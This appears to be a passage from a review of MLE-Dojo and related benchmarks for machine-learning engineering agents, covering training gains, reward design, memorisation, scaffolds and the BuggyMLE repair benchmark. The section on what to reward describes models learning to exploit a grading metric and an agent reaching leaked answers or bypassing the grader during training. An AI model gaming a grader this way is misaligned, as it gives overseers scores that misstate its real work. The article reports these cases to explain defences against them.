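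MLE-Dojo's tasks contributed to the third of these figures. The pool for that stage had 134 tasks from MLE-Dojo, 154 that the researchers built from other Kaggle competitions, and more based on 164 scientific papers. They excluded tasks that overlapped with the test, so the gain of 15 percentage points doesn't come from practising the same competitions. But the model trained on the whole mixture, so there is no way to tell how much it would have gained without MLE-Dojo.

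This result also suggests that fine-tuning doesn't have to be as fragile as it was in the Meta study. Du and colleagues tested the finished model in their own scaffold and in Claude Code, a general-purpose coding scaffold. In Claude Code, it won medals in 69.7% of attempts, compared with 42.4% for the original model. It may have held up better than Meta's model because it learned from a wider range of examples, or because reinforcement learning followed the fine-tuning.

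Other projects have borrowed MLE-Dojo's format rather than its tasks. In October 2025, several of the MLE-Dojo researchers, including Qiang, released MLE-Smith to deal with the shortage of tasks, since Kaggle has held only a limited number of suitable competitions. MLE-Smith uses language models to turn ordinary datasets into competition-style tasks, and it produced 606 of them from 224 datasets. Generated tasks have no human leaderboard, however, so researchers would need something else to compare with to get a HumanRank score.

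The Frontis-MA1 researchers assembled 5,758 tasks, including 3,362 that they generated with an extended version of the MLE-Smith pipeline and kept after filtering. They packaged every task in MLE-Dojo's layout and used language models to reject tasks with leaked answers, too little data or targets that a trivial rule could predict.

*Frontis-MA1* trains the model on four kinds of step: drafting a program, improving one, debugging one, and combining two. A separate search program decides which step to use at each point. With the search program held fixed, training raised the medal rate of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on MLE-bench Lite from 39.4% to 60.6%, and the share of humans it beat from 58% to 76%. A smaller model improved by a similar amount. This is good evidence that training on a large collection of such tasks works. MLE-Dojo supplied the design of the task package.

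### What to reward

Reinforcement learning can also fail to help, or even make a model worse. Du and colleagues tried three methods on the fine-tuned model that won medals in 62.1% of attempts. A standard method, which compares whole attempts at the same task, lowered the rate to 56.1%. A second method, which also scored only the final result, gave 60.6%. Their own method raised it to 72.7%. It gives a reward after every completed experiment, so the model doesn't have to work out which of the many decisions in a 12-hour attempt deserve the credit. (The percentages fit a total of 66 attempts, so the fall from 62.1% to 60.6% is a single medal.)

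The Meta researchers tested a similar idea. Their usual reward gave some credit for the correct reply format and a valid submission, and more for passing the human median and each medal threshold. They compared it with a sparse reward that gave credit only for the correct format and for gold. Qwen3-30B won medals on 13.6% of the MLE-bench Lite tasks with the sparse reward and 27.3% with the usual one, and its rates of valid submissions were 86.4% and 100%. Gold was so rare that most attempts under the sparse reward gave the model almost nothing to learn from.

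HumanRank falls between these two designs. It gives partial credit, but a script that crashes just before writing its predictions gets no rank. A separate reward for producing a valid file would probably help a small model that rarely does so.

Sparse rewards also make a model more likely to learn to exploit the metric. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), which shares two authors with the MLE-Dojo paper, the reward for a valid solution is the grader's score, so a trick earns as much as a well-built model with the same score. If nearly every attempt earns nothing, the first success has a large influence on training, and the model may learn a shortcut before it finds a legitimate solution. The study's results are also the best of 128 samples taken after training, so they show what the model could reach with many tries rather than how it usually performed.

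MLE Agent's rule against guessing without machine learning has no effect on training unless somebody inspects the code, because the reward depends only on the predictions. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* describes a leak that careful preparation missed. The team had removed revealing material from their coding tasks, but an agent still reached related content through software the scaffold had installed. They now review the actions in each trajectory and discard any that exploit leaked answers or bypass the grader. Anyone training a model in MLE-Dojo would be wise to do the same.

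## What do the results say about automating machine-learning work?

MLE-Dojo's results deserve more weight than many other claims that AI can do skilled work. Its tasks are practical, such as predicting which of a bank's customers are dissatisfied or which tissue samples contain cancer. An agent's code has to run and its predictions have to match hidden answers, so describing a sensible approach isn't enough. The grading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and agents are compared with large numbers of people who worked on the same problem. Scores have also risen quickly. Gemini-2.5-Pro beat 62% of human entrants on the MLE-Lite tasks in 2025. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* says its 2026 model beat 90.3% on nearly the same tasks.

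Doing well in Kaggle competitions is still far from doing a machine-learning engineer's job. A high leaderboard rank may be easy to get, and the model may reproduce old solutions from its training data. People may have done the hard part by setting up the task or designing the scaffold. The job may also include work that Kaggle competitions don't.

### How high is the bar?

A baseline solution can beat about half of a Kaggle leaderboard, which ranks everyone who entered, including people who made only one quick attempt. For *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) built a baseline for each of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite, to use as raw material for a debugging test. On average, these baselines beat 49.1% of the human leaderboard.

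Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged about 50% over MLE-Dojo's 50 tasks, so it seems to perform like someone who can build a sound baseline rather than like an expert. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ and the 2026 baselines could use methods that the original entrants didn't have.

Newer models meet a much higher standard. When Du and colleagues tested several of them on MLE-bench Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won medals on 77.3% of the tasks and beat the median human on 90.9%. In a large competition, a medal means finishing in the top 10% of teams. Casual entrants also make medals easier to win, because the number of medals grows with the number of teams, but they can't explain most of this result. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

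The choice of tasks also favours the agents. Qiang and colleagues looked for tasks that need little computing and that many people had completed, partly because such tasks are easy to check. This excludes problems that need weeks of computing and probably favours problems with well-known methods.

Newer results answer part of the objection. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested an agent on 30 MLE-bench competitions, 25 of them of medium or high complexity. Running GLM 5.2, the agent had a medal rate of 62.5%. One of the 30 is the taxi-fare competition, where the eight models of 2025 beat fewer than 0.1% of human entrants on average. The researchers now count it among the tasks that Kimi K3 solves.

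### What people do before the agent starts

In every Kaggle task, someone has already collected the data, stated the goal and fixed the metric, so MLE-Dojo doesn't test whether an agent can do that work. A company that wants to keep its customers, for example, has to decide what counts as losing one, which records to use, how much harm a false alarm does, and whether a prediction would change what anyone does.

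How much the results matter for automation depends on what "machine-learning engineering" includes. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as turning a dataset and a modelling objective into a working solution. By that definition, an agent in MLE-Dojo does nearly all of the work. But many machine-learning engineers also choose the objective, find the data and maintain the model once it is in use, and MLE-Dojo doesn't test these tasks.

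One reply is that people could set up the tasks and leave the rest to agents, which would still automate a lot of skilled work. Agents can also do some of the setup. Du and colleagues used them to turn finished competitions into new graded tasks, including the code that splits the data and scores the predictions. People then reviewed the results and removed tasks with faulty labels or scoring, and the competition hosts had already chosen the questions.

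### Remembered and leaked answers

Winning Kaggle teams often publish their code and explain how they won. Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which probably includes many of these accounts. A model's high rank in an old competition may therefore partly reflect memorized solutions.

Brilliantov and colleagues checked their agent's code for copying by comparing saved versions of its programs with 1,350 human solutions to the 30 competitions, about 925,000 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the smaller file appeared in the other. They flagged a pair if both this overlap and the longest matching passage were greater than in 95% of comparisons between two human solutions. No pair met both conditions. At the 99th percentile, the overlap between the agent's code and a human solution was 2%, compared with 45% between two human solutions.

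This is good evidence against copying, but it can't rule out a more useful kind of memory. The agent could remember which models and tricks won a competition and write new code that uses them. For example, it used pseudo-labelling, in which a model's own predictions on unlabelled data become extra training examples. The researchers describe this as independent rediscovery, but the technique is popular on Kaggle, and a model trained on Kaggle's forums could have learned it there.

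Jin and colleagues show how useful such knowledge can be. They had one agent turn winning solutions from 148 competitions into written advice for a second agent, which worked on 12 other competitions. The 148 excluded any competition that could have drawn on the 12, such as later editions or competitions that reused their solutions. The advice raised the second agent's average normalised score by 123.9%, and it helped on all 12 tasks when the agent could look up the parts it needed.

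Human experts also learn from past competitions, and this general know-how is part of the skill that these benchmarks should measure. Remembering the solution to the same competition would presumably help even more. Only knowledge of the particular competition makes a score misleading, and no one seems to have measured how much of it the leading models have.

An agent may also look up solutions while it works. Jin and colleagues point out that some systems search the web or consult collections of Kaggle write-ups, and that removing the tested competition by name isn't enough to prevent leaks. For example, a gold-medal notebook from the second AI Mathematical Olympiad on Kaggle reuses code from the winner of the first. Such concerns are one reason the MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions.

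Mistakes in preparing the tasks can leak answers too. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired four MLE-bench competitions before comparing their agent with others. One was missing data that the original entrants had, and the other three leaked answers. In a task about finding structures in kidney images, for instance, the agent's folder contained the outlines it was supposed to draw. MLE-bench's maintainers have documented all four faults but left them in place so that existing leaderboard results remain valid.

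All four competitions are in MLE-Dojo's full collection, but none is among its 50 evaluation tasks, so these faults can't have affected the published scores. Qiang and colleagues wrote their own preparation scripts, which may not have the same problems. The scripts are worth checking before anyone trains an agent on those tasks.

### How much does the scaffold contribute?

People designed scaffolds such as AIDE to choose each next step, so the model only writes the code for it. A high score with such a scaffold is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

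Brilliantov and colleagues tested how much this planning still helps. They started with a simple setup in which the model writes a complete script in one reply and sees the error message if the script crashes. They then gave the model direct access to files and a command line, so it could look through the data and run small tests as it went. This access made the biggest difference of anything they tried.

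More elaborate agent setups brought no significant gain. Four ways of searching through candidate solutions performed about equally well. Running three copies of the agent in parallel didn't help either, and letting them message each other made the results worse. On a set of 14 tasks, the medal rate fell from 55.7% for a single agent to 33.3% for three that could communicate.

The researchers' preferred agent, Malena, runs in one long session with a few simple tools. The scaffold displays the time left and prompts the agent to continue whenever it stops early. The table compares Malena's medal rate, in percent, with those of three published scaffolds. All had 24 hours per task and the same hardware.

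| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8 | not tested | 20.0 | 22.2 |

No scaffold beat the simple agent with the two strongest models, but MLEvolve's more detailed guidance seems to help Gemma 4, the weakest. With that model, MLEvolve beat a clearly larger share of humans, though the difference in medals was within the margin of error. The researchers built Malena themselves and may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals, although they also fixed bugs in the other scaffolds and tried alternative settings. They tested only models they could run on their own machines, so the results don't cover the leading closed models.

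This strengthens the case for automation, since a strong model can now organise a day of experiments with little outside direction. It can also judge its own work fairly well. With GLM 5.2, the solutions Malena chose had a medal rate of 62.5%, compared with 65.0% if someone had used the hidden answers to pick its best submission each time. Malena made its choices without seeing its test scores, while agents in MLE-Dojo's published runs could see theirs.

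The cost is also modest. The researchers estimate that a 24-hour attempt with GLM 5.2 costs about $12 for model time and $24 to $85 for computing.

### Working on a larger codebase

In MLE-Dojo, every submission comes from one self-contained script, whereas engineers more often inherit a project with many files and have to change part of it without breaking the rest. Wu and colleagues, who include three of MLE-Dojo's authors, criticize existing benchmarks because agents mostly edit a single file through a fixed set of actions. They also say that many of these benchmarks are largely saturated. That seems fair for the easier Kaggle tasks, but a medal rate of about 60% on the harder set of 30 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

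The alternative, BuggyMLE, starts with a working project. One agent adds bugs anywhere from data loading to the final predictions. Automated checks confirm that the bugs crash the program or lower its score, and a further step tests each change separately to find which ones do harm. A second agent must then repair the project without seeing the original code or a list of the bugs. It can run any command and edit any file.

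For the benchmark, Wu and colleagues made four versions of each of their 22 MLE-bench Lite projects, with 1, 5, 10 and roughly 50 bugs. A full repair must restore the score to at least 99% of the original without bypassing the damaged parts. A language model also inspects the code to confirm that every verified bug is gone.

They tested 14 models, including versions of a small one that they had trained themselves. The best full-repair rate was 95.5% with one bug and 9.1%, or two projects out of 22, with about 50. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved both. Its results, in percent, were:

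| Bugs | Full repair | Score recovered | Human leaderboard beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5 | 99.8 | 57.2 |
| 5 | 31.8 | 88.4 | 44.6 |
| 10 | 13.6 | 92.2 | 46.7 |
| About 50 | 9.1 | 77.8 | 43.9 |

The fall in full repairs partly reflects the strict pass mark. An agent with a 95% chance of fixing each bug independently would fully repair 95% of projects with one bug, 60% of those with ten, and 8% of those with 50. Claude Opus 5.5's rate fell much faster than this between one bug and ten, so the pass mark doesn't fully explain the fall. Projects with several bugs may also be harder to diagnose because one bug can hide another.

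The other two columns fell much less. With ten bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 92% of the original score on average but fully repaired only three of the 22 projects. A Kaggle-style grader scores only the predictions, so it would rate most of that work highly despite the bugs still in the code. Those bugs could matter a great deal to an engineer building on the project or running it on new data.

Some bugs don't show up in the agent's own tests. In one case, the program matched each prediction to a label one place off. The score on the validation data stayed at 0.953, while the score on the hidden test data dropped to 0.017. All the models whose repairs the researchers checked bug by bug were worse at fixing bugs of this kind than other bugs. In MLE-Dojo, the agent would see the low test score immediately. An engineer with a new problem often gets no such warning until the model is in use.

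BuggyMLE is also artificial, because few real projects go from working to having 50 separate faults, and the researchers built the 22 projects for the benchmark. A human expert judged 27 of 30 sampled bugs to be plausible in real code, but a language model gave high realism scores to only about half of the bugs it rated. Some of the most realistic bugs were poor modelling choices, such as a badly chosen training setting, which another engineer might not call bugs. The 9.1% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents succeed at ordinary maintenance.

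The benchmark shows that repairing a project and building a solution from scratch are partly separate skills. Wu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on similar repair tasks, and its full-repair rate on projects with one bug rose from 13.6% to 72.7%. The share of tasks it solved in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from ordinary software, also rose from 24.3% to 33.0%. But when it wrote machine-learning solutions from scratch, its Kaggle rankings improved in some settings and got worse in others. If training on one skill doesn't reliably improve the other, a high HumanRank score is weak evidence that an agent can maintain a large codebase.

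### From engineering to research

A team can get much faster at writing code without getting much faster overall. If coding takes up a third of a project's time, an agent that wrote the code instantly would shorten the project by a third. People would still spend the remaining time deciding what to try, waiting for models to train and working out what the results mean.

Research also involves choosing which questions to work on, and none of these benchmarks tests that. NatureBench, which comes closest, asks agents to beat the published results of recent papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Brilliantov and colleagues ran Malena on 40 of its tasks, and it beat the published result in 26.7% of attempts with Kimi K3 and 21.7% with GLM 5.2. The agent could check its score any number of times, and its best score counted. This is impressive, but the original researchers had already chosen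 the question, gathered the data and decided how to measure success, so beating their results doesn't show that an agent can tell which problems are worth working on.

The difference may matter less in AI research than in other sciences. AI companies often want a model that makes fewer errors for the same cost, and that goal comes with data and a metric, much like a Kaggle competition. Agents that are good at set tasks could speed up this kind of research even if people still chose all the questions.
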